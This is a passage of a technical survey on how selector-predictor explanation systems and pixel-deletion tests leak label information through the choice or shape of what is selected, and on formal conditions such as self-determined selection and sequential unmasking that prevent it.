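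P(positive | g selected a full stop) = 0.6.

The predictor trains only on what the selector picks, so it learns that a full stop suggests a positive review. The selector then lowers its loss by picking full stops more often from positive reviews and less often from negative ones, which strengthens the pattern and makes the predictor rely on it more. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work overlooked this because it treated text the selector had shaped as a fair sample of the data. In one example, which they describe as cherry-picked, a trained system reduced a positive review to a single full stop.

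Such a pattern can persist even if a better selection exists. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* gives an example with two sentences, the first more informative than the second. The selector can pick either one, and the predictor can specialise in either one:

| | Predictor specialises in sentence 1 | Predictor specialises in sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | loss 1 | loss 10 |
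| Selector picks sentence 2 | loss 20 | loss 2 |

If both networks have settled on sentence 2, the loss is 2. Changing only the selector raises it to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20, so training tends to leave both unchanged. The paper is about uninformative selections, but training would preserve a code for the same reason once both networks had adapted to it.

To test how easily a predictor learns from meaningless text, Liu and colleagues trained a selector whose only objective was to pick about 10% of each beer review. They then trained a predictor on these fragments. It labelled about 95% of the training reviews correctly, close to the accuracy of a predictor trained on full reviews. To check whether the fragments contained real opinions about the beer, they gave the same fragments to the full-review predictor, which was right only about 58% of the time. They conclude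 that the first predictor had learned to treat trivial patterns as evidence.

That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence of signalling than the digit result. A predictor trained on full reviews may handle fragments badly even when they are informative, so the 58% could understate how much information they contain. More importantly, the predictor trained on fragments did poorly on new reviews. A consistent code would have worked on those too, as the one-pixel code did on new images, so most of the 95% probably comes from memorising accidental patterns in the training reviews. The experiment shows that a predictor readily finds patterns in meaningless fragments, which is how the feedback loop starts, but it does not show that the loop continues from there.

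Another of their tests is more directly relevant to trained systems. They trained a second selector as an attacker, to pick words from each review that would make the predictor give the wrong label. The attacker often succeeded against the standard design. When they also trained the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, a method they call A2I, the attacker's success rate fell to about 50%, or chance. However, some of the successful attacks may have used real opinions, because a positive review can include a complaint.

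### Predict, select, predict

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that "select, then predict" can become "predict, select, predict". The selector is trained to choose words that lead the predictor to the right answer, and the surest way to do that is to predict the answer from the whole input first. Nothing in the design prevents this. The predictor then only repeats the selector's hidden prediction, whereas people who see the highlighted words tend to assume that the selector summarised the text before any prediction was made, and that the predictor based its answer on the summary.

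They thought the only way to keep a selector from signaling through its summary was to give it no access to the task. No existing system did this, and they expected it to be hard.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether a system's selections reveal its decisions in practice by training a separate network to guess each decision from the mask, without any words.

| Dataset | Guessing at random | Mask from Lei and colleagues' design | Mask from FRESH |
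|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50% | 69.1% | 54.2% |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 50% | 59.7% | 52.2% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 25% | 41.4% | 35.4% |
| Medical trials (Evidence Inference) | 33.3% | 33.5% | 38.9% |

Most of the masks carry some information about the decision, but as Jacovi and Goldberg note, this does not prove that the predictor uses it. Some of the information may also come from the length of the text, which a mask reveals, rather than from the selection. On the news dataset, a classifier given only the length, punctuation and capital letters of the full text predicted the decision correctly 41.4% of the time, the same rate as the network given the masks from Lei and colleagues' design.

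These text systems lose accuracy, which also suggests that they had not found a complete code. Jacovi and Goldberg report that Lei and colleagues' design makes about 22% more errors on IMDB than a similar model that reads the full text. With a complete code, the selector could pass on a full-text model's prediction without losing accuracy.

### Plausible words that did not decide the answer

A selector's choice can conceal the basis for a label even when it picks plausible words rather than odd punctuation or positions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who liked a film about the history of Iran but was disappointed by its length. The system wrongly labels the review negative because the selector relied on "Iran", which was a stronger sign of a negative review in the training data than "disappointed". But its developers had also trained the selector to match highlights made by people,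 who avoid citing a country's name as a reason. It therefore passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the output positive.

This case is harder to detect than the one-pixel code, because the selected word alone supports the answer. It can also pass Camburu's check, because the two answers match if the system labels "disappointed" as negative when that word is the whole input. A tester can find the dependence only by replacing "Iran" with something else, and would have to think of trying that.

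Zheng and colleagues disguise their counting selector in a similar way. A full classifier first labels the review. The selector then picks the three most positive words for a positive label, or the three most negative for a negative one. These words look like a convincing explanation, but in a mixed review the selector could have picked equally convincing words for the opposite label.

They also studied how two trained systems select words from short film reviews. They replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym, such as "writer" with "author", and kept only the cases in which the prediction stayed the same. The selection still changed in 34% of cases for one system and 23% for the other. In the first system, about 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. This shows that whether the selector picks a word can depend on minor wording choices elsewhere in the sentence.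 It is not evidence that unselected words affected the answers, because the predictions did not change.

People could not make sense of these choices. Graduate students with machine learning experience looked at ten of a system's decisions, then tried to match selections to the original and reworded sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about what they would have got by guessing.

### Training the parts separately

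If codes come from joint training, training the selector and predictor separately might prevent them. In FRESH, Jain and colleagues first train a support model to predict the label from the full text, and use it to score each word's importance. An extractor then keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken passage. Finally, they train a new predictor on the extracts alone. The extractor gets no feedback from this predictor, so the two cannot gradually develop a shared code. FRESH therefore avoids the objective behind Jethani and colleagues' lemmas, which rewards the selector for short signals that the predictor can decode.

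This is a real improvement, consistent with the lower figures for FRESH on three of the four datasets in the table above. If the system joins the extracted words without gaps, the predictor also has no access to their original positions, so it may not receive some of the information that a mask reveals.

But separate training removes only the incentive to signal. The support model has learned the task and read the whole text, so its scores can depend on the verdict it has reached. FRESH therefore has the order "predict, select, predict" built in. The final predictor trains on extracts paired with labels, so it can learn any link between the two, even an unintended one. The counting system from Zheng and colleagues is another example, since its classifier and predictor also train separately. Zheng and colleagues add that a single network could learn to imitate both the classifier and the one-word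 or two-word rule. Anyone inspecting the finished system would then find an ordinary selector and predictor.

This matters for one of the uses Jain and colleagues have in mind, finding out whether a model exploits sensitive features such as gender. Suppose a support model has learned to mark down women who apply for a job. It could give high scores to the modest phrases in women's letters and to the confident phrases in men's. Gender would then determine which phrases the predictor saw, even though the predictor never saw the applicant's gender and every extract looked like a fair reason for the decision.

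Jacovi and Goldberg propose "predict, select, verify", which gives up the claim that the model ignores the unselected text. The model first answers from the full text. A selector then looks for a few words that lead the same model to the same answer, and the system checks that they do. The selection cannot influence the answer, because the answer comes first. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) applies a similar idea to microscope slides, which software cuts into many small tiles. A fixed classifier diagnoses the slide from all the tiles. A separate network then looks for a small set of tiles that is enough by itself for a confident diagnosis, while the remaining tiles are not.

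Zheng and colleagues object that the check runs the model on text with most of the words missing. If the model never trained on such text, its answer may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce this problem by including randomly masked texts in training. Even when the check is reliable, it shows only that the selected inputs are enough to produce the answer. The model also processed the unselected inputs, which may have contributed just as much.

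## What the shape of a removed region reveals

If someone blacks out the sunglasses in a photograph exactly along their edges, no pixel of the sunglasses remains, but the black patch is shaped like sunglasses. The mask, or pattern of covered pixels, depends on the object it hides, so its outline can identify that object. This is an implicit flow, like the information carried by a selector's choice of text or pixels.

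Researchers delete pixels to test explanations of image classifiers, but the test goes wrong if the classifier can use the shape of the deleted region. Some vision models also pick out a region of an image and then classify the image from that region alone, but the second stage receives the region's outline along with its pixels.

### Deleting pixels to test an explanation

An attribution method scores each pixel for how much it contributed to a classifier's answer. To check the scores, researchers delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far accuracy falls. A steep fall suggests the method found the pixels that mattered. Researchers can also delete the lowest-scoring pixels first, which should hardly change accuracy.

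A classifier may also fail because it wasn't trained on images with holes. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches in a photograph of a flatworm, and ResNet-50, a standard network, labelled it a crossword puzzle. A method called ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids this problem by training a new classifier on the damaged images. But the new classifier can then learn to infer the label from the shape of the holes.

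Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, work out how much the holes contribute. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after the software has deleted pixels and filled the gaps. Write I(A;B) for the number of bits that A and B reveal about each other, and I(A;B|D) for what they reveal to someone who already knows D. There are two ways to add up what x′ and M together reveal about C, starting with either one:

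I(C;M) + I(C;x′|M) = I(C;x′) + I(C;M|x′).

Rearranging gives their decomposition:

I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′).

- I(x′;C) is the class information in the filled image, which limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. With two equally common classes, one bit allows perfect accuracy, and half a bit puts the best possible accuracy between 75% and 89%.
- I(C;x′|M) is what the filled image adds for someone who already knows the mask. This is what Rong and colleagues want the test to measure.
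- I(C;M) is what the mask reveals by itself.
- I(C;M|x′) is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the filled image. It is large when the filling hides the mask well.

Suppose the software gives every deleted pixel a reserved value that appears nowhere else. Anyone who has x′ can then read M from it. M therefore adds no information beyond x′, so the last term is zero and the mask's own information counts in full towards the result.

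Rong and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method marks the object, and the test deletes it. If both sides are equally common and only plain background remains, filling the hole with a reserved value gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The retrained classifier uses the hole's position to classify every image correctly. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the test gives a good method the worst possible score. If the filling matched the background perfectly, the sum would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and accuracy would drop to 50%, as it should.

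The leak can also make a useless method look good. For example, a method might always delete pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. In a test that deletes the lowest-scoring pixels first, the retrained classifier stays accurate, and the method gets a perfect score.

The first term is an imperfect measure of what the remaining pixels show. If the mask alone determines the class, this term is zero even when the object is still clearly visible, because the pixels can't add any information about the class.

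### How much real masks reveal

To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, without pixel values. The masks came from eight attribution methods applied to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from the most revealing method, the network identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images. A mask can reveal the class without tracing the object's outline because, as in FRESH, the attribution scores can reflect the prediction of a classifier that has processed the whole input.

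After the software filled the gaps with the dataset's average colour, a small network could still recover the mask by telling filled pixels from original ones, with almost no errors.

Their alternative, noisy linear imputation, estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

missing pixel = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) / 12.

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise, so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact averages. When the test used a constant colour to replace the half of the pixels that one attribution method scored highest, a retrained classifier was still 75% accurate. With noisy linear imputation, accuracy was 68%.

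With the new filling, different versions of the test also ranked the eight methods more similarly. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

| Versions of the test compared | Constant colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring first and lowest-scoring first, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-scoring first and lowest-scoring first, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
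| Retrained and not retrained, highest-scoring first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and not retrained, lowest-scoring first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it now made little difference to the rankings. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), takes 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

They suggest that leakage may explain much of the earlier disagreement, but their other results make this less certain. A generative network, which fills the gaps with plausible content, hid the mask even better, but the rankings for the two deletion orders agreed less, with a correlation of 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. On Food-101, a set of larger photographs, noisy linear imputation raised the correlation from −0.26 to 0.26 with retraining but lowered it from 0.32 to −0.03 without retraining, which is how ROAD works. Rong and colleagues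 note that the methods' scores were often very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. The accuracy of the network trained on masks alone is much stronger evidence of a leak than the rankings.

### Ways of removing a region

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that there is no agreed best way to erase information from an image. The methods differ in what they reveal about the hidden pixels and the mask.

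| Method | What it reveals about the hidden pixels | What it reveals about the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | nothing | the full outline, unless visible pixels have the same colour |
| Blur | coarse shapes and colours | an area without sharp detail |
| Noisy linear imputation | only what the neighbouring pixels suggest | a smooth patch, harder to detect |
| Generative infilling | only what the rest of the image suggests, sometimes in detail | very little if the gap is small |
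| Layer masking | nothing | which internal values are missing |
| Dropping tokens | nothing | which positions are missing |

Generative infilling can defeat the purpose of a deletion test. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) point out in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* that if someone masks a dog's snout, the generator may draw another one because a snout is most likely to be there. The generator works from the visible part of the dog, so the original pixels have not leaked, but the classifier still sees a snout when the test was supposed to show how it does without one.

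Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token, so a patch can be removed by dropping its token. Jain, Salman and colleagues left out the tokens for the hidden patches, and their transformer still recognised the flatworm or gave a related answer, such as "sea slug". *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also claims that models can discard tokens without this bias.

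When a transformer drops the masked tokens, each remaining token still carries a code for its original position, so the gap is detectable. In the left-or-right task, if every remaining token comes from the right half, the object was on the left. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore overstate the effect when they write that dropping tokens would make a transformer completely insensitive to the mask's shape. Jain, Salman and colleagues trained their models on ordinary images or on images with random gaps. Neither kind of training rewards a model for learning what a gap means, but training on informative gaps would.

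Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, which compute each internal value from a small neighbourhood and therefore can't skip patches. At every layer, the method erases the hidden area and extends the visible values slightly across its edge, so that the network doesn't detect a false boundary. It keeps only results that depend on at least one visible input. In one test, which removed increasing amounts of each image in random patches, accuracy averaged over all amounts was 18% with black patches, 24% with grey ones and 58% with layer masking. For a fixed mask, the hidden pixels can't affect the result, but the mask itself still can, because it determines which internal values the network has to work with.

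### Object-shaped and broken masks

To find out whether classifiers use a mask's outline, Balasubramanian and Feizi hid each object behind a mask of exactly its shape. They then cut each mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to opposite corners of the image. The rearranged mask covers the same area but no longer has the object's outline. It also uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should rise, but it should rise less if the original outline was helping the classifier.

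On average, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with object-shaped masks and the highest with broken ones. With black and grey masks, accuracy rose less between the two shapes, which suggests that the object-shaped outlines had been helping the model recognise the object. The difference was especially clear for sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive shapes. For T-shirts, accuracy could be higher when a shirt-shaped mask covered the whole shirt than when parts of it were visible.

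The experiment doesn't fully separate shape from colour, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks are often grey. Colour can also cause errors: when the masks were black, the classifier often labelled the prairie grouse as a black grouse.

A network trained on images with grey patches performed much better on grey-masked images overall, but it still seemed to use the outlines of sunglasses and megaliths.

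High accuracy after an object has been removed may come from the background rather than a leak. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) replaced objects with a black silhouette, a black box, or a box covered with copies of the background. Models trained on each kind of image identified the missing object's class about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The models trained on background-covered boxes had no black shape to use, yet they did about as well as the others, so most of the models' accuracy probably came from the scenery.

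### Testing practice in 2026

Leakage-aware testing is available but not yet standard, judging by a small sample of recent work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey with a checklist for reporting results, calls insertion and deletion curves a standard evaluation tool. These curves track a classifier's output as the software adds or removes pixels in order of importance. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) uses them as its test of faithfulness.

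Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, also rely mainly on insertion, deletion and ROAR with an average-colour filling. They defend retraining by arguing that it teaches the model to treat the filled values as uninformative. Rong and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since a retrained model can learn to use the pattern of filled pixels.

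Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge the leak and add ROAD as a separate check. Their method came first under both kinds of test, but the choice of test affected how other methods ranked. For one network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a rival method called SAMP ranked third of ten by the difference between insertion and deletion scores, and eighth under ROAD. The two tests differ in other ways too, so leakage may not be the cause.

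*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) proposes four criteria for a reliable test, none of which concerns leakage through the mask. It criticises ROAD because the filled images still differ from those the classifier trained on.

### Models that look again at a chosen region

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) presents iFAM, a system that uses masks inside the model. It is meant to stop a classifier from relying on the background, for example by calling an animal a cat because it is indoors. The first stage, a selector, reads the whole image and marks the tokens that seem to belong to the object. The second stage, a predictor, classifies the image from those tokens alone.

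Many earlier models applied the mask late, to activations that already contained information from the background. iFAM instead blocks attention to and from every unselected token in every layer of the second stage, much as a span block does in a language model. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, iFAM identified the species 86% of the time, compared with about 76% for models with late masks and 68% for a similar transformer without a mask.

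Aniraj and colleagues write that the second stage cannot use any information from outside the mask. Like the certification of exclusion, this holds only while the mask stays fixed, and the first stage reads the background before choosing the mask. Suppose it learns this rule:

if the photo was taken indoors then S := the whole animal else S := the animal without its tail

Every selected token then belongs to the animal, so a person who inspects the masks would see only animals. But the second stage can still determine from the selection S whether the photo was taken indoors.

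The selected region can carry information in several ways:

- Its size alone can carry a lot. An image of 196 tokens allows 197 sizes, almost enough to give each of the 200 bird species in their main test its own size.
- Its location is visible to the second stage because each token has a position code. On a chest X-ray, the first stage could select an area nearer the top or the bottom depending on whether it had seen a drainage tube elsewhere.
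- Its outline has the most capacity. If the first stage could select any combination of the 196 tokens, its choice could carry up to 196 bits.

Aniraj and colleagues acknowledge that a selector can encode the class in its choice of region. To counter this, they add training objectives that favour regions matching consistent parts of objects, such as a bird's head. This should make arbitrary patterns less likely, but it does not limit what the region can reveal. They also train both stages together, which lets the second stage's errors influence how the first stage selects.

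Aniraj and colleagues report that a simpler selector without these objectives did worse. On photographs of cats and dogs, accuracy on the hardest group fell from 88.6% to 79.1%. However, the simpler selector also marked one part instead of four, so the missing objectives may not account for the whole drop. The drop also does not show that the simpler selector used a code, because it may just have selected more background. The full system sometimes selects background too. When the team let it mark eight parts, one of them consistently captured indoor furnishings. A user can see such a part and remove it, and doing so raised accuracy on the hardest group from 78.8% to 81.7%. Inspecting the parts in this way would not reveal a code based on the size of the region.

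Unlike Rong and colleagues, Aniraj and colleagues do not measure how well the mask alone predicts the class. The result would be hard to interpret anyway, because a heron's outline is legitimate evidence that the bird is a heron. A better test keeps the object and changes the background. Aniraj and colleagues ran a version of this test on images in which Xiao and colleagues had pasted objects onto new backgrounds. iFAM was 93.5% accurate when the background came from another image of the same class and 91.1% accurate when it came from a random class.

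This gap of 2.4 points is much smaller than the 6.0-point gap for a comparable transformer without a mask. But if iFAM's answers did not depend on the background, there would be no gap. Some of it may come from tokens at the object's edge, which contain background pixels that the second stage receives. The rest must come from changes in which tokens the first stage selects.

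## Conditions under which a selection leaks nothing

The second stage of iFAM ignores the background only while the mask stays fixed, and the same limit applies to the systems that select words. But some selectors read the whole input and still leak nothing. Whether a selector leaks depends on how its choice of positions relates to the values at those positions.

The system's answer is f(s(x), x_s(x)), where s(x) is the set of positions that the selector chooses for input x, x_s(x) the values there, and f the predictor. Four conditions limit how unselected inputs can affect s(x), and each one implies the next:

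1. Constant selection: s(x) is the same for every x.
2. Open control: s(x) depends only on inputs that the selector always shows.
3. Self-determined selection: if x′ agrees with x at every position in s(x), then s(x′) = s(x).
4. Non-encoding selection: for anyone who knows the selected values, learning that the selector chose those positions gives no further information about the label.

Conditions 1 to 3 apply noninterference to selectors and can be proved from the definitions alone. Condition 4 comes from *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024).

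### Showing what controls the choice

If the selector always chooses the same set A, the system computes f(A, x_A), which depends only on x_A, so noninterference holds for every input outside A. Dropping a column from a table and showing the same five test results for every patient are both constant selections. The second is safe but wasteful, because different patients need different tests.

Open control lets the selection vary. A lender's system could always show the predictor whether an applicant is employed or self-employed, then show payslips for employed applicants and business accounts for self-employed ones. If applicant x′ agrees with applicant x on everything the selector shows for x, both have the same employment status. The selector therefore makes the same choice for both, and the predictor receives the same positions and values. A type system accepts a branch on a public variable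 for the same reason.

In the three-bit example, the label usually follows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and the selector shows the relevant bit but never c. Open control fixes this by having the selector always show c as well, so an explanation such as "c = 1, a = 1" includes everything that could change the answer. The drawback is that the selector has to show two inputs instead of one.

### When the shown values determine the choice

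The inputs that control the choice can differ from case to case, as long as the selector shows each one it uses. A hospital system might always show blood pressure, add a kidney test if the pressure is high, and add an ultrasound scan if the kidney test is abnormal. It doesn't always show the kidney test, but it does whenever it uses the result to decide what else to show, so its selections are self-determined.

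To prove that this is enough, suppose x′ agrees with x at every position in s(x). Then

f(s(x′), x′_s(x′)) = f(s(x), x′_s(x)) = f(s(x), x_s(x)).

The first step holds because s(x′) = s(x), and the second because x and x′ have the same values at those positions. Changing the unselected inputs therefore cannot alter the answer, which is the guarantee meant by "certification of exclusion".

The condition is also necessary if the predictor can be any function of the selected positions and their values. Suppose it fails, so that some inputs x and x′ agree on s(x) but s(x′) ≠ s(x). A predictor that outputs 1 when the selected positions are s(x) and 0 otherwise then gives different outputs for x and x′, although the two inputs differ only outside s(x).

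An explanation is a set of positions with their values, and it fits every input that has those values at those positions. If selections are self-determined, each input fits exactly one explanation that the system can give. An input that fitted the explanations for both x and x′ would receive both selections, so the two explanations must be the same.

In the leaking three-bit system, the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 fits both the explanation "a = 1" and the explanation "b = 0", which lead to opposite answers. An auditor can therefore show that a deterministic selector fails the condition, without seeing any hidden values, by finding two different explanations that fit the same possible input. *Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, proves that ruling out such overlaps is the only way to guarantee, for every population, that an observation reveals no more than the fact it states.

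### The definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues describe a selector that helps distinguish pneumonia from a cold. It reads the full record, then shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour if it isn't. Neither fact is medically relevant, but the choice between them reveals the diagnosis.

Their definition compares what the label's probability would be with and without knowledge of the choice. Let v be a set of positions, a the values there, and E_v a variable that is 1 if the selector chose exactly v and 0 otherwise. A selector encodes if, with positive probability, it gives explanations (v, a) for which the label y and E_v are statistically dependent given x_v = a. If it does not encode, then for practically every explanation it gives,

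P(y | x_v = a and s(x) = v) = P(y | x_v = a).

The left side uses everything the predictor receives, and the right side uses only the values. When the selector shows a = 1 in the leaking three-bit system, the probability that y = 1 is 0.9 on the left and 0.7 on the right.

Puli and colleagues prove that for encoding to occur, the shown values must not determine whether the selector chooses v, and the label's distribution must depend on whether it does. Self-determined selections therefore never encode. If such a selector gives the explanation (v, a), it chooses v for every input with x_v = a, so E_v is always 1 for those inputs and carries no information about the label.

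The converse fails, as Puli and colleagues show with a selector that depends on noise. A version for the three-bit example adds a fourth coin, d, unrelated to the label. The selector shows a when d = 1 and b when d = 0. After it shows a = 1, the probability that y = 1 is 0.7 whether or not d is known, so the selector does not encode. But if a = 1 and b = 0, a predictor that repeats the bit it receives answers 1 when d = 1 and 0 when d = 0, so changing d, which is never selected, reverses the answer.

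Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, call the same problem label leakage. They also define feature leakage, in which the selection reveals something about the unselected values. In their example, the label is the sum of two independent bits:

| First bit | Second bit | What the selector shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first bit = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | second bit = 1 |
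| 1 | 0 | second bit = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing |

The predictor never receives more than one bit, but it can recover both bits and the label exactly because each row looks different to it. Oosterhuis and colleagues write that feature leakage implies label leakage when inputs and labels are correlated. The selector that follows d is a counterexample, because its selection reveals d but nothing about the label.

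Self-determination is equivalent to non-encoding for every possible label. If the label is the whole input x, non-encoding requires that the selection reveal nothing about x beyond x_v. A deterministic selector meets this requirement only if it makes the same choice for every possible input with those values.

### Random selectors and missing data

Some selectors draw their selection S at random, with probabilities that depend on x. For them, self-determination becomes the requirement that, for every v,

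P(S = v | x) depends only on x_v.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has neither label leakage nor feature leakage exactly when the probability of each selection v depends only on x_v, the values it shows. Under this condition, if two inputs x and x′ agree on v, the system is equally likely to select v and give any particular answer on both, because the probability of selecting v and the probability of the answer given that selection both depend only on x_v.

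Statisticians have used this condition since 1976, when Donald Rubin introduced it for data with gaps. They call the gaps "missing at random" if

p(m | x) = p(m | x_m),

where m marks the entries that are present. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) states it in this form, which is the same as the condition for random selectors. For example, if a clinic records everyone's blood pressure and orders a heart scan only when it is high, the missing scans are missing at random, because the recorded pressures account for the gaps. If people with high incomes refuse to state them, the gaps depend on the missing values.

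*Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (2026) also describes data "missing completely at random", where the gaps are independent of the whole record. Such a selection is like a constant one, except that it varies at random. Engineers can build a selector to meet one of these conditions, whereas analysts of survey data usually have to assume one because they don't control who answers.

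The Monty Hall puzzle shows what goes wrong otherwise. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. He had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, but could have opened either door 2 or door 3 if it was behind door 1. If he tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the car is twice as likely to be behind door 2 as door 1. A contestant who learns only that door 3 hides a goat, and ignores how the host chose it, would wrongly treat doors 1 and 2 as equally likely.

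The host's choice of door carries information about the doors he leaves closed. Grünwald and Halpern restate a theorem of Gill, van der Laan and Robins that explains the error. One can update on a shown fact and ignore how it was selected exactly when the chance of showing it is the same in every situation consistent with it. Opening door 3 meets this condition only if the host always opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1, and opening door 2 meets it only if he always opens door 2 in that situation. He can't do both, so no way of choosing satisfies the condition for both doors.

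Randomness can sometimes make a selection safe, but the guarantee may be fragile. An example from *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random* (Gill and Grünwald, 2008) can be applied to a form with three boxes, exactly one of which is ticked. The selector tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two unticked boxes to show. It shows box 3 with probability 1/2 whether the tick is in box 1 or box 2, so the condition holds.

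This works only if the coin is fair and nobody sees it. Suppose the selector shows the lower-numbered unticked box when the coin lands heads. Someone who knows the coin landed heads and sees box 2 can conclude that box 1 has the tick, because otherwise the selector would have shown box 1. Software usually generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who learns the seed can draw the same conclusion. A safer design uses the random numbers to choose among several selectors, each self-determined, and then runs the chosen one. Even someone who knows the seed then learns only the shown values.

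### Asking for one input at a time

A system can guarantee self-determined selections by reading one input at a time and choosing each one based only on the values already read. A decision tree, for example, tests one input, follows the branch for that value, and repeats until it reaches a leaf. The selection is the set of inputs it tested.

The proof is by induction on the system's requests. Suppose x′ agrees with x on everything the system requests when it processes x. The first request is the same for both inputs because the system has read nothing yet, so the answer is the same too. If all requests and answers match so far, the system must either make the same next request for both inputs or stop for both. The whole selection is therefore the same.

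Information pursuit meets the condition in the same way. It selects each question by how much information the answer is expected to add to the answers so far. If a network processes a whole image to answer the questions, however, the guarantee covers only the answers, not the pixels. Glimpse-based attention, in which a network processes one small patch of an image and then selects the next, also meets the condition if each selection depends only on patches already processed. Some versions start with a blurred copy of the whole image, which then counts as a shown input.

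Oosterhuis and colleagues turn this idea into a general method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR). At each step, a network receives only the values selected so far. It outputs a probability of stopping and, if the process continues, probabilities for which inputs to add. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that SUWR never leaks, however its networks are trained.

Small changes would break the guarantee. If the system could drop an input after using it, it could read c, show only a, and recreate the leaking three-bit selector. If a component with access to the whole input decided when to stop, the number of inputs shown could leak information about the hidden ones. Scoring each possible selection from its own values and then applying a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities would also break the guarantee because, as Oosterhuis and colleagues point out, the softmax denominator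 depends on every input. Masking attention after the softmax fails for the same reason.

Statisticians developed a similar procedure that repeatedly narrows down a record's possible values by checking whether the true one lies in some subset of those that remain. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (2011) quotes Gill, van der Laan and Robins as saying that they "cannot conceive of a more general mechanism" that one would expect to meet in practice. Oosterhuis and colleagues make the stronger conjecture that, if every combination of input values can occur, SUWR can reproduce every selector that doesn't leak.

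That conjecture is false. *Separating decision tree complexity from subcube partition complexity* (2015) notes that every decision tree divides the possible inputs into non-overlapping groups, each defined by fixed values at some positions, but that such divisions are more general than trees. Köhler-Schindler and Steif (2024), in *A study of distributional complexity measures for Boolean functions*, give one for deciding whether three bits are all equal. Read as a selector, it refutes the conjecture:

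| Input | What the selector shows |
|---|---|
| 000 | all three bits |
| 111 | all three bits |
| 100 or 101 | first bit = 1, second bit = 0 |
| 010 or 110 | second bit = 1, third bit = 0 |
| 001 or 011 | third bit = 1, first bit = 0 |

Each input fits only one explanation, so the selector in the table is self-determined and leaks nothing. SUWR has to choose its first bit before seeing any values, and it can never drop that bit. Whichever bit it starts with, the selector leaves that bit out for some inputs, so SUWR cannot reproduce the selector. Asking for bits in sequence is therefore a safe way to build a selector, but not the only one. If the bits are fair coin flips, the selector reveals 2.25 bits on average, while the best system that asks for one bit at a time needs 2.5.

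### What the guarantee costs

A SUWR system must make its first choice blindly, in the same way for every input. If a leak-free selector may show only one input, and every combination of values can occur, then its entire choice is blind. The probability of showing input i can depend only on x_i, so write it as g_i(x_i). For every x,

g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + … + g_d(x_d) = 1.

If only x_1 changes, every other term stays the same, so g_1(x_1) must stay the same too. The same argument applies to each input, so none of these probabilities depends on x.

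In the three-bit example, this means that no leak-free system that shows one bit can be right more than 70% of the time. The leaking selector's other 20 percentage points of accuracy came from c. Likewise, if every combination of pixel values could occur, a leak-free selector limited to one pixel would have to choose it without looking at the image.

Oosterhuis and colleagues used such limits to expose leaks. They took ten fair bits and defined the label as

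(x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8 + x_9x_10)².

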